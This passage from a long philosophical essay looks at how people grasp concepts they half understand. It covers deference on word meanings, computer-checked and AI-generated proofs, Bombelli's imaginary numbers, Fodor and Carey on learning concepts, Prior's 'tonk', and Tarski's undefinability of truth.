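Andrew Woodfield accepted this for some cases, such as a tourist in Prague who reads "kachna" on a menu and orders it without knowing that it means duck. But he thought it was a mistake to extend the account to ordinary half-understanding, because people come to understand a word gradually, while quotation marks are either there or not. Recanati agreed that this was a problem and revised his account. He now says that anyone who picks up a public word also gets a deferential concept, which slowly merges with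 others as the person learns more. He admits he doesn't know how the merging works.

On Recanati's revised account, acquiring a concept takes very little. He quotes the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who tells her readers that she has just given them a concept of African dormice by mentioning them. In one sense she has, since they can now wonder what these animals eat. But if having a concept means being able to apply it, reason with it and explain it, they have barely started to acquire one. Recanati and Donnellan therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both say that the woman doesn't know what arthritis is, but they disagree about whether she can have a thought about it anyway. Recanati's comparison with "I" and "you" makes a good case that she can. By the same reasoning, the chess clerk could have thoughts about zugzwang as soon as somebody told him the word, but he would be no closer to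 understanding it.

Recanati's Groundedness Thesis also sets a limit on deference. The student can rely on her lecturer, and the lecturer on another scholar, but somebody at the end of the chain must use the word without relying on anyone else. If everybody used "elm" deferentially, the word would pick out no tree. This suggests that different accounts fit different cases. The woman's chain ends with doctors who can recognise an inflamed joint, so her belief is about arthritis. The student's chain ends with Lacan. If he had a definite idea in mind, she has a belief about the unconscious, though she understands it poorly, and if he didn't, she believes only that a certain sentence is true. She can't tell by introspection which of these beliefs she has.

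### Checking a proof and seeing why it works

Not understanding what a theorem means is different from not knowing why it is true. Almost anyone can understand Fermat's last theorem, which states that no three non-zero whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number above 2. Very few people can follow its proof. Everyone else accepts the theorem on authority, but their belief is still about numbers. Sperber points out that a student may first believe a theorem because her teacher says so, and later believe the same theorem because she understands the proof.

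Someone who has checked every line of a proof may still not see why the theorem is true. The first few odd numbers add up to squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove that this always happens, suppose that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the pattern continues. A reader can verify the algebra and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Laying out a square of pebbles with *n* on each side can help her see the connection. To make the square one pebble larger each way, she needs *n* pebbles for a new row, *n* for a new column and one for the corner, for a total of 2*n* + 1, the next odd number.

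The four-colour theorem made accepting proofs one does not understand a matter of public dispute. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

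Their strategy isn't hard to follow. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and choose one with as few countries as possible. Every map with fewer countries can then be coloured with four. If the chosen map contained a country with only three neighbours, one could shrink that country to nothing, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, so the fourth would be free. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, so the chosen map can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in any such map. The computer checked that each could be ruled out in a similar way, though usually with far more work, so no map needs five colours.

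Mathematicians could understand the proof of the four-color theorem as a whole, but nobody could read through all the cases the computer had checked. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what counts as a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is correct. Accepting the four-color theorem also requires believing that the computer worked properly, which Tymoczko compared to believing the result of an experiment.

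Tymoczko illustrated the worry with a story about Martian mathematicians and their brilliant colleague Simon. Simon publishes many proofs that the others can follow. Then he starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write out, and his colleagues trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that both are appeals to authority. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that a proof too long to survey is still a proof. On his view, surveyability matters only because people need some way to check for mistakes, and a computer is another way to check. Kempe's proof supports Teller's view, since it was wrong even though it was short enough for anyone to read.

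Teller's reply deals with whether the theorem is true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston wrote that few people had doubted the theorem or its proof, and that the controversy came from a wish for human understanding as well as truth. He compared it to the experience of people who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers on their first computer and then find that they don't want the list. Thurston also described many ways to think about the derivative in calculus, for example as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, or the straight line that best fits a curve near a point. Someone could verify proofs about derivatives from the formal definition alone without having any of these in mind.

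As a young man he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field. He thought this was partly because his papers gave them results without the background they needed to think as he did. Later he put more effort into passing on his ways of thinking.

### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a proof follows fixed rules at every step. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used one called Coq to check the entire proof of the four-colour theorem, including the parts that people had checked by hand. Many mathematicians now use a similar program called Lean. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the statement follows from the definitions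 and the axioms the user has allowed.

The kernel does the clerk's job extremely well, working by the form of the expressions without needing pebbles, slopes or maps. A mathematician who trusts it therefore begins with the belief that a formula follows from certain others. To reach a belief about numbers or maps, she has to read the formula and understand what it means. Lean can't do this for her, because the intended meaning exists only in the informal statement she started with.

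Small mistakes at this step can have large effects. Suppose someone enters Fermat's last theorem and forgets to require that the numbers be non-zero. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean would correctly certify that the statement as entered is false, although this would not refute Fermat's theorem. Conversely, Lean would certify that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and therefore no exceptions. In a research paper, the conditions in a theorem may contradict each other in ways that are much harder to spot.

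Familiar symbols can also mislead. Lean's standard library defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0, for the convenience of having every division produce a number. In the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 is also 0. A reader who gives these symbols their school meanings may form a false belief from a true formula. So a person can safely skip a proof that Lean has checked, but somebody has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This takes far less work than reading the proof, though for some theorems it still requires an expert.

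### The manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American as reporting that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt.

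The number fell to 719 within a day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, that leaves more than 200 without one. Lean catches mistakes like a wrong sign in a calculation, so the withdrawal is a reason to treat the results without formalisations more cautiously. In February, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

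International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some very large claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't solve even approximately in a reasonable time, and a resolution of the free group factor problem, a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. Mathematicians hadn't confirmed either of these results. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up and consulted about the release said the manuscripts included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but it reportedly didn't endorse them.

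Most people who read that a machine has settled the free group factor problem are in Lisa's position. They can believe that it has without knowing what the problem is. Specialists in operator algebras understand the problem, so they can have a belief about the algebras themselves, and the rest of the public can defer to them on what such statements mean.

It is less clear who understands the proofs. A day after publication, mathematicians were still asking how to verify the results and whom to credit, and experts often need months or years to review a major proof. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. It has also promised to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the most important results, which suggests that publishing the proofs was not enough.

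Its earlier results give some idea of what to expect. In August OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Scientific American reported that experts who studied the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from other mathematicians' recent work without proper citation. This was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. It is also evidence that the experts understood much of those proofs, since one can't recognise a colleague's idea in an argument one can only check line by line. OpenAI also says, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that its disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points has already inspired further work. If human mathematicians did that work, they probably understood the disproof well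 enough to use its ideas, though the report of further work comes from OpenAI itself.

According to an OpenAI statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts for the August results together with the model, which then formalised them. This makes it more important that a person reads the formal statements. If a model misreads a problem, it can prove the wrong statement, formalise it faithfully and pass Lean's check.

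The problems in these collections mostly use terms that mathematicians had already defined. A long proof may also define new terms, and Lean will check the proof whether or not anyone understands them. A reader can replace a new term with its definition, then do the same for the terms in that definition, until only familiar ones are left. This may give her a new concept, or it may leave her with a formula several pages long and no new concept.

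## Whether rules for a new symbol can teach a new concept

In the sixteenth century, Italian algebraists began to calculate with a symbol that none of them could explain, the square root of a negative number. Every number they knew gave zero or a positive number when squared, so no number they knew could be the square root of −1. Yet the calculations led to correct answers, and mathematicians now understand these square roots thoroughly. Searle's operator also gets correct answers from symbols he doesn't understand. The history of algebra suggests that a person who starts in his position can sometimes come to understand the symbols.

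### Bombelli's cubic equation

In 1545 the Italian physician and mathematician Gerolamo Cardano published a formula for equations that contain the cube of an unknown number. For an equation of the form *x*³ = *px* + *q*, it gives

*x* = ∛(*q*/2 + √*D*) + ∛(*q*/2 − √*D*), where *D* = (*q*/2)² − (*p*/3)³

For example, if *x*³ = 6*x* + 9, then *D* is 20.25 − 8 = 12.25, and its square root is 3.5. The formula gives ∛8 + ∛1 = 2 + 1 = 3, which is correct because 27 = 18 + 9.

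The equation *x*³ = 15*x* + 4 looks no harder. But here *D* is 4 − 125 = −121, so the formula gives

*x* = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

An algebraist could say that *x*² + 1 = 0 had no solution, but he couldn't say that of *x*³ = 15*x* + 4, because 4 is a solution: 64 = 60 + 4. Cardano had noticed the problem by 1539, when he wrote about it to Niccolò Tartaglia, who had told him the formula. Tartaglia couldn't explain it. Cardano later did a similar calculation and called it as subtle as it was useless.

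Rafael Bombelli, a hydraulic engineer, found the way through in a book of 1572. He had what he called a "wild thought". The two expressions under the cube roots differ only in a sign, so perhaps the cube roots themselves differ only in a sign. He treated √−1 like any other number, except that its square is −1. *solving cubics* gives the check in modern notation:

(2 + √−1)³ = 8 + 12√−1 − 6 − √−1 = 2 + 11√−1

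11√−1 equals √−121, because 11² is 121. So the first cube root is 2 + √−1, and by the same reasoning the second is 2 − √−1. Their sum is 4, because √−1 and −√−1 cancel.

According to ThatsMaths' *Raphael Bombelli's Psychedelic Leap* (2016), Bombelli was the first person to state rules for calculating with numbers like √−1. He did not say what they were. Complex Analysis' *A Brief History* dates their full acceptance to the 1800s, after mathematicians had found a way to picture them. In this picture, ordinary numbers lie along a horizontal line, and √−1 is a point one unit above zero. Multiplying a number by √−1 rotates it a quarter turn around zero. Two quarter turns take 1 to −1, so the square of √−1 is −1.

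So people used the symbol correctly for over two hundred years before they had a good interpretation of it. Bombelli already had part of the concept, since he could apply it to new equations, draw conclusions with it and teach others to use it. Unlike Searle's operator, he could also check his result. His calculation began and ended with ordinary numbers, so he could put 4 back into the equation and see that it worked.

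### Leibniz on thinking blindly

Leibniz thought that people nearly always reason with signs without attending to what the signs mean. In his 1684 essay *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas*, he gives the example of a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand equal sides. When he reasons about one, he doesn't think through what a side, equality or a thousand is. He uses the words in place of the ideas and remembers that he knows what they mean. He calls this "blind or symbolic thinking" and says that people do it in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else, because nobody can keep every part of a complicated idea in mind at once.

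Bombelli was thinking blindly in a more serious sense than Leibniz, because he could not have explained √−1 if someone had asked him, whereas Leibniz could have explained "side".

Leibniz also warned that a phrase can seem to make sense, because each of its words does, and still contain a contradiction. His example was "the fastest motion". If a wheel turned with the fastest possible motion and one spoke were extended past the rim, the end of the spoke would move faster than the rim, so the rim's motion wouldn't be the fastest. People who reason with the phrase without analyzing it may not notice the contradiction. Leibniz therefore wanted a definition to show that the thing it defines is possible.

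Bombelli had no such guarantee, and applying a familiar rule to −1 would have led him to a contradiction. For positive numbers, √*a* × √*b* = √(*ab*). Applied to −1, this rule gives √−1 × √−1 = √1 = 1. But √−1 × √−1 is −1 by definition, so 1 = −1. Anyone who calculates with the new symbol has to give up this rule while keeping most of the others, and a person who doesn't know what the symbol means has little basis for deciding which to give up.

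### Why Fodor thought nobody could learn a more powerful concept

If Bombelli and his successors got a new concept out of rules, they seem to have done something that Jerry Fodor considered impossible. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against examples.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only out of concepts she already has.
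3. The correct hypothesis has to express the same thing as the concept she is learning.
4. So a learner who arrives at the correct hypothesis could already express the concept.
5. So nobody can learn a concept that goes beyond what her existing concepts can express in combination.

Suppose a teacher tells a girl that 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime and that 4, 6 and 9 are not. She might guess that "prime" means odd, but 2 and 9 refute this. She might then guess, correctly, that a prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. To think of this, she needed the concepts of number and division. On Fodor's account, she has gained a word and a useful combination of old concepts, but she still can't think anything she couldn't have thought before.

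Fodor once also held that people are born with the concepts most words express. He thought that most words have no definition, so their concepts can't be combinations of simpler ones. The Harvard psychologist Susan Carey (2014) uses the name "Mad Dog Nativism" for the thesis that every concept with a simple word of its own is innate, which would include the concepts of galaxy and cancer. This conclusion is hard to believe, but it depends on Fodor's view about definitions. Rejecting that view doesn't answer his main argument, which needs only the five steps above.

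Most of Fodor's critics attack the opening premise. In *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) hold that people can learn, in more than one way, concepts that aren't built out of old ones. Carey has worked out one of these ways in detail.

### How children learn what counting is for

According to *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011), babies have three ways of dealing with quantity, none of which can represent exactly seven. They can keep track of separate objects, but only up to three or four. They can sense roughly how large a group is, but can't tell ten things from eleven. They are also ready to learn the grammatical difference between one thing and several, but this doesn't help with exact numbers above three.

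Psychologists test which number words a child understands by asking her for specific numbers of objects. In the version described in *Early number word learning*, the experimenter first asks the child to give a puppet one toy car. If she does, he asks for two, and he keeps raising the number by one after a success and lowering it by one after a failure. A child counts as a "two-knower" if she gives two cars correctly at least two times out of three, but fails at least two times out of three when asked for three. If she can reliably give five, he credits her with knowing how counting works.

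American middle-class children learn to recite the number words and go through the motions of counting shortly after their second birthday, but they don't yet know what counting has to do with how many things there are. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* reports that a child of about thirty months will hand over one fish when asked for one, and several when asked for any other number. She learns "two" seven to nine months after "one", and later "three" and sometimes "four". Then, at about three and a half, she works out what the rest of her number words mean all at once.

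Carey explains this last step by what she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. At first the child knows only the order of the words in the list "one, two, three, four", so Carey calls the words placeholders. The child separately learns to apply "one", "two" and "three" by matching small groups of objects against groups she remembers. She then notices that these words also begin her list, and that each step along the list goes with one more object. She concludes that this holds for the whole list, so "seven" must mean one more than "six".

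If this is right, the child does test a hypothesis, but she needed the words in the list to state it. She also never translates "seven" into terms she had as a baby.

Carey finds the same process in older children who learn about density. Their teacher gives them the formula *D* = *W*/*V*, density equals weight divided by volume. Many of them don't distinguish weight from density, and some insist that a grain of rice weighs nothing. To them the formula means only that something equals something else divided by something. In lessons designed by the psychologist Carol Smith, they discover that fifty grains of rice weigh something, which can't be true if each grain weighs nothing. They also study drawings of boxes with dots in them, where the boxes stand for volume, the dots for weight and the number of dots per box for density. By the end they can say which objects will sink in a given liquid.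 Before the lessons they couldn't have stated the rule for this, because they had no concept of density.

Defending Fodor, the philosopher Georges Rey objects that Carey confuses having a concept with showing that one has it. Carey grants that children have some logical abilities apart from their number systems. With "same", "not" and "everything", a mind can already express that there are exactly two cookies: there is a cookie, there is a cookie that is not the same as the first, and every cookie is one of those two. A longer sentence of this kind can express that there are exactly seven. No two-year-old thinks such a sentence, but Fodor's argument was about what a child's concepts could express in principle.

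Rey's objection preserves Fodor's conclusion but makes it much less interesting. Between the ages of two and four, children become able to think about exactly seven fish, whatever their minds could in principle have expressed all along. Carey's account is about that change, and the evidence for her account is good.

Carey's account leaves open how people learned to count before there were number words to recite. In *The Prehistory of Number Concept*, Overmann, Wynn and Coolidge suggest that objects, perhaps beads on a string, served as the list. A string of beads has an order, as a list does, and each added bead makes it longer by one, so its users would have had both halves of Carey's comparison available.

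### Two ways to go on after nine

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield argue in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (2006) that the comparison can't teach a child what numbers are. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and who understand "one", "two" and "three". Both conclude that the next word on the list always means one more object. Fran then learns to count in the ordinary way, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan to start again after "nine". Jan says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for either eleven or twenty-one.

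Jan follows the rule that she and her sister discovered, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her ten numbers form a circle, whereas the natural numbers go on for ever. Rips and his colleagues conclude that the rule has no content beyond the words a child has memorised, because until she knows how the list continues, "the next word" doesn't refer to anything. They distinguish this from the ordinary risk of generalising from a few cases, because the twins aren't choosing between two ways to go on after "nine" when they haven't heard of either.

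To exclude counting systems like Jan's, a child would also have to know that the list has a first word that never comes after another, that two different words never have the same next word, and that she can reach every word in the list from the first by repeatedly moving to the next. The German mathematician Richard Dedekind used these conditions to define the natural numbers in 1888. Rips and his colleagues say that a child who knew all this would already have the concept, so she wouldn't need to bootstrap it.

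Defenders of Carey reply that the induction works if the child starts with suitable meanings for the first few words. If "one" means a group that matches a single object, Jan would notice that something had gone wrong when her count of eleven cookies ended at "one". But the reply doesn't deal with a sister who goes from "nine" back to "five". Her "one" to "four" would be normal, and she would use "five" for both five cookies and ten. Rips (2008) also points out that the child's step is an ordinary empirical generalisation, not a mathematical proof by induction, which establishes something for every number.

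The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a three-year-old who passes the cookie test understands the natural numbers, including that they never end. It is weaker against the claim that she now understands "seven", because that requires only the part of the list she knows, which doesn't loop back to the start.

### Programs that learn to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought*, built a computer model of the process. It starts with simple operations, such as recognising a group of one, two or three objects, removing an object from a group and moving to the next word on the list. It combines these into small programs, each representing a possible meaning of the number words, and rates programs more highly if they are short and fit how people use the words.

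With few examples, the best program handles only "one". With more examples, better programs add "two" and then "three". Eventually the best program is one that works differently. If a group has one object, it answers "one". Otherwise it sets one object aside, finds the word for the rest by the same procedure, and gives the next word on the list. For three dogs, it sets aside one dog and then another, arrives at "one", and moves up to "two" and then "three". This program works for every word on the list, so the model, like the children, goes suddenly from using the first few number words correctly to using all the ones it has listed.

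The model shows that a learner can get from isolated number words to counting by weighing evidence in the ordinary way. It doesn't refute Fodor, because its programmers gave it every operation it needed, including the ability to write a procedure that calls itself. It could therefore express the counting program from the start and only had to find it.

Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, make this criticism and add evidence for it. The earlier model learns from how often its guesses fit, so extra practice with "one", "two" and "three" shouldn't help a child who already understands those words. But an intervention study by Gibson and colleagues in 2020 found that practice in counting small groups makes the leap come sooner. The earlier model could also be adjusted so that the leap came after "two", which no one has seen children do. In the model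 Das and her colleagues propose, a three-knower is ready for the leap because she has two steps along the list that match two additions of an object, and she notices the coincidence. She then treats the number words as a new kind of quantity, which she can reason about without picturing objects.

They present this as an answer to Fodor, because the means to invent a new kind of quantity are general and hard to use until the list of words suggests it. Fodor could reply that the learner was still born with those general means. No computer model can settle this against him, since a program can construct only what its programming language allows. The models are more useful for explaining why children learn in the order they do.

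Other evidence concerns what language contributes. Slovenian has a special grammatical form for two things, and children who speak it learn "two" earlier than English-speaking children do. Chinese doesn't mark the plural as English does, and Chinese children are slower to learn "one". *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* compares 145 children, some of them deaf or hard of hearing, who were first exposed to English or American Sign Language early or late. The late group was at a disadvantage even with small quantities. But children who learn a language late miss much more than number words, so this is weaker evidence for Carey than the Slovenian result.

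Das and her colleagues also discuss a finding that complicates Carey's claim that children who succeed at one test of counting succeed at all of them. In 2012, Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found that many children who can hand over any number of objects they are asked for can't say whether six or nine is more, or whether seven and one more make eight or nine. These children count correctly but draw very few conclusions from it. So for some time a child who counts is in much the same position as the chess clerk, though she later comes to understand what she is doing.

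### Tonk

Rules for a new symbol can also go wrong in a way that no amount of practice would put right. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published a short paper against the idea that a word like "and" gets its whole meaning from rules of inference. The rules for "and" are simple. From *A* and *B* taken separately, one may infer "*A* and *B*". From "*A* and *B*", one may infer *A*, and one may infer *B*. If these rules are enough to give "and" a meaning, Prior suggested, then other rules should be enough to give a meaning to a new word, "tonk":

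- From *A*, infer "*A* tonk *B*".
- From "*A* tonk *B*", infer *B*.

The first rule for "tonk" lets us go from "7 is prime" to "7 is prime tonk 8 is prime", and the second lets us go from there to "8 is prime". The same two steps lead from any sentence to any other, so a person who accepts "tonk" can prove anything. A clerk could follow both rules perfectly without learning a concept, because "tonk" doesn't express one.

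The American logician Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules can give a symbol its meaning as long as they fit the rules already in use. His test was that adding the symbol and its rules to a language should produce a conservative extension, which means that it allows no new inferences among sentences that don't contain the symbol. "And" passes because its rules only let us infer *A* and *B* from "*A* and *B*", and we needed both to infer "*A* and *B*" in the first place. "Tonk" fails because its rules let us infer "8 is prime" from "7 is prime", which the old rules did not allow.

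Rules can also be too weak. Belnap considered a word, "plonk", whose only rule lets one infer "*A* plonk *B*" from *B*. The rule is harmless, but "or" and "if … then" both obey it, since *B* implies both "*A* or *B*" and "if *A* then *B*". So the rule doesn't settle what "plonk" means, much as the twins' discovery didn't settle how to go on after "nine". Belnap therefore also required the rules to fix the symbol's role uniquely.

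Whether "tonk" is harmful depends on the logic it is added to. The philosopher Romero Rodríguez explains that its rules cause trouble only if inferences link up, so that if *B* follows from *A* and *C* follows from *B*, then *C* follows from *A*. Belnap had noticed that in a logic without this assumption the rules for "tonk" might do no damage. *Talking with Tonkers* goes further and defends the view that Prior rejected, on which any rules at all can give a symbol a meaning. But even if "tonk" means something in a language with ordinary inference, speakers of that language could prove every sentence in it, including those without "tonk", so they would learn nothing about a number by proving that it is prime.

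Bombelli's symbol passes Belnap's test, though nobody could show this in his lifetime. In the 1830s the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton replaced each number of the form *a* + *b*√−1 with a pair of ordinary numbers, (*a*, *b*), and gave a rule for multiplying pairs:

(*a*, *b*) × (*c*, *d*) = (*ac* − *bd*, *ad* + *bc*)

The pair (0, 1) multiplied by itself gives (−1, 0), so it can serve as √−1. Anyone can now rewrite a proof that uses √−1 as a proof about ordinary numbers, so the symbol could lead to a contradiction only if ordinary arithmetic already contained one. Leibniz had asked for this kind of definition, and it also fits Fodor's view, since it builds the new concept out of old ones. But mathematicians found the definition more than two centuries after Bombelli, when they were looking for something that would fit the rules they already had, so they did not learn to use √−1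 by first guessing that it was a pair.

Belnap's condition suits words like "and" better than concepts about the world. Children who learn about density can use an object's weight and size to predict whether it will sink, which they couldn't do before. So the new concept and its laws let them draw new conclusions in their old vocabulary, which a conservative extension rules out. (Some rules for the word "true" do the same in arithmetic.) In science, these new conclusions are a reason to want the concept, but they have to be checked by observation, in this case by putting the objects in water.

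### What the operator is missing

Searle's operator has rules and gives right answers, so neither can explain why Bombelli and the children learned more than he does. Feedback alone doesn't seem to explain it either. If a bell rang whenever the operator handed out a wrong character, he could look for his mistake and become more accurate, but the bell would give him no reason to think about hamburgers. Schoolchildren get this sort of feedback on fractions for years, yet Carey reports that half of the American students who take the SAT, a university entrance test, don't understand fractions and decimals. A common mistake is to add ½ and ⅓ by adding the tops together and the bottoms together, which gives ⅖. A pupil who thinks of fractions as amounts of cake can see without a teacher's help that this is wrong, because ⅖ is less than the half she began with.

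Freedom to explore matters more. Bombelli knew some rules and could decide what to do with them, and his wild thought was a guess about what might happen if he tried something. The operator follows a rulebook that fixes each step. He could still experiment in his spare time, and he might find many regularities among the characters. But he would be like someone who has learned rules for unfamiliar marks and can't find out by exploring whether they are for adding or multiplying, because all the rules together fit both.

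The man in the Chinese room mainly lacks a link between the symbols and something he already understands. A child can apply "one", "two" and "three" to cookies before counting makes any sense to her. Bombelli's calculation began and ended with ordinary numbers, and this was enough, although he knew of no application for √−1 itself. A new symbol doesn't need a direct link to things if the symbols used with it have one. A few such links may be enough. In Levesque's Summation Room, a man adds by following a pamphlet of unfamiliar marks. If somebody told him which marks stood for one pebble and for two, he could soon discover that he was adding, and he would have the concept of a sum without any change to his rules.

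The same help would do less for a man working through a language model by hand. He could learn that a certain character means "hamburger", but he would see that character only before and after thousands of years of arithmetic, and no one could explore rules on that scale. It would do more for the chess clerk, whose instruction for the dotted circle already compares Black's score if he passes with his score if he moves. If somebody told the clerk that the columns were moves in a game, that the players had to take turns, and that the numbers showed how well Black was doing, he could read that instruction as a definition of zugzwang.

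## Truth in a language and the richer language needed to define it

An English sentence could give the chess clerk the concept of zugzwang because English has all the words the definition needs. Some languages lack the means to define certain concepts. The best-understood case is truth. In the 1930s, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that truth for sentences of arithmetic cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic itself, though it can be defined in a richer language.

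### What a definition of truth has to do

In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) wanted to capture the ordinary meaning of "true" precisely enough to reason with. His test was that the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The left side only mentions the sentence, while the right side uses it to talk about snow, so the test is not as empty as it looks. The difference is easier to see across two languages: the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

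A definition of "true" for a language passes the test if an equivalence like this follows from it for every sentence of that language. We can accept the equivalence without knowing whether the sentence is true. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true can still be certain that it is true if and only if every such number is the sum of two primes.

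Tarski called each equivalence a partial definition, since it explains the truth of one sentence. A language can have infinitely many sentences, so nobody could list all the equivalences. The task is to find one finite definition that implies them all. Any two definitions that do this will agree about every sentence. For instance, both must count "snow is white" as true if snow is white and as untrue if it isn't.

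### A sentence that denies its own truth

In English, the test leads to a contradiction. Tarski considered a sentence in his own article that read, in effect, "The sentence on this line is not true." By his test, that sentence is true if and only if the sentence on that line is not true. Since it is itself the sentence on that line, it is true if and only if it is not true. Philosophers call this the liar paradox.

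The language of arithmetic has words for numbers, addition, multiplication, "equals", "not", "and" and "every". It has none for sentences, but this does not by itself rule out the liar paradox, because numbers can stand for sentences. The logician Kurt Gödel gave each symbol a number. If "0" gets 1 and "=" gets 2, we can code "0 = 0" by using 1, 2 and 1 as powers of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the sentence from 90.

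Suppose now that somebody has found an arithmetical formula, "*x* is True", that holds of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences.

1. Formulas with a blank, such as "*x* is even", have code numbers too. Real ones are enormous, but let this one be 60. If we fill the blank with the formula's own number, we get "60 is even", which is true. If "*x* is prime" is number 72, the same step gives "72 is prime", which is false.
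2. Filling in a blank is a mechanical operation on symbols, so it corresponds to a calculation with code numbers, which the language of arithmetic can describe.
3. The language therefore also contains the formula "Filling the blank in formula *x* with *x* gives a sentence that is not True." Let this be number 1,000.
4. Filling its blank with 1,000 gives "Filling the blank in formula 1,000 with 1,000 gives a sentence that is not True."
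5. The sentence that this describes is the sentence itself. So it is true if, and only if, it is not True, and "True" does not hold of exactly the true sentences after all.

No arithmetical formula can define arithmetical truth. Asay (2013), in *Tarski and Primitivism About Truth*, sketches the same proof using the phrase "is not true of itself" and asks whether that phrase is true of itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), a formula of arithmetic can define truth for arithmetic sentences without "every" or "some", and for sentences that use these words up to any fixed level of complexity. But each such definition leaves out more complicated sentences. A formula can also define which sentences are provable from a given list of axioms, since checking a proof is mechanical. Because no formula can define truth for all arithmetic sentences,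 the provable sentences can't be exactly the true ones. If all the axioms are true, then some true sentences have no proof, which is a famous result of Gödel's.

### What the richer language adds

Tarski concluded that we need two languages to define truth, an object language (here, arithmetic) and a metalanguage. The metalanguage has to include everything in arithmetic, or translations of it, as well as names for arithmetical sentences. It must also be "essentially richer" in its logic.

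For arithmetic, it is enough to be able to talk about sets of numbers as well as numbers. We can then describe a set of code numbers by the way sentences are built up. It contains the code of an equation just when the two sides are equal. It contains the code of "*A* and *B*" just when it contains the codes of both parts, and the code of "not *A*" just when it lacks the code of *A*. It contains the code of "every number is *F*" just when it contains the codes of "0 is *F*", "1 is *F*" and so on. A sentence is true if its code belongs to such a set. The set is infinite and no arithmetical formula picks it out, so a person has to be able to speak of sets directly to give this definition. (Many languages don't have a name for every object, as arithmetic does for every number. Tarski handled them with a relation he called satisfaction, in which snow satisfies "*x* is white".)

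The liar paradox can't return, because the new word "true" belongs to the metalanguage and applies only to sentences of arithmetic, none of which contain the word. We would need a third language to define truth for the metalanguage, and so on up a hierarchy.

"True sentence of arithmetic" is therefore an exact example of a concept that one language can't express and another can. The proof doesn't rely on intuitions about what it would be like to sit in the Chinese room.

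### Three sets of rules for a new word

Suppose a woman speaks only the language of arithmetic and reasons from the Peano axioms. These are the standard axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. By induction, if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next one does too, then all numbers have it. We can't define truth for her in her own language, but Tarski also allowed us to add "True" as an undefined word and lay down rules for it. For several sets of rules, logicians have worked out whether she could then prove anything new that doesn't contain the word "True". If she couldn't, the rules are a conservative extension, as Belnap required of new rules and as the rules for "tonk" are not.

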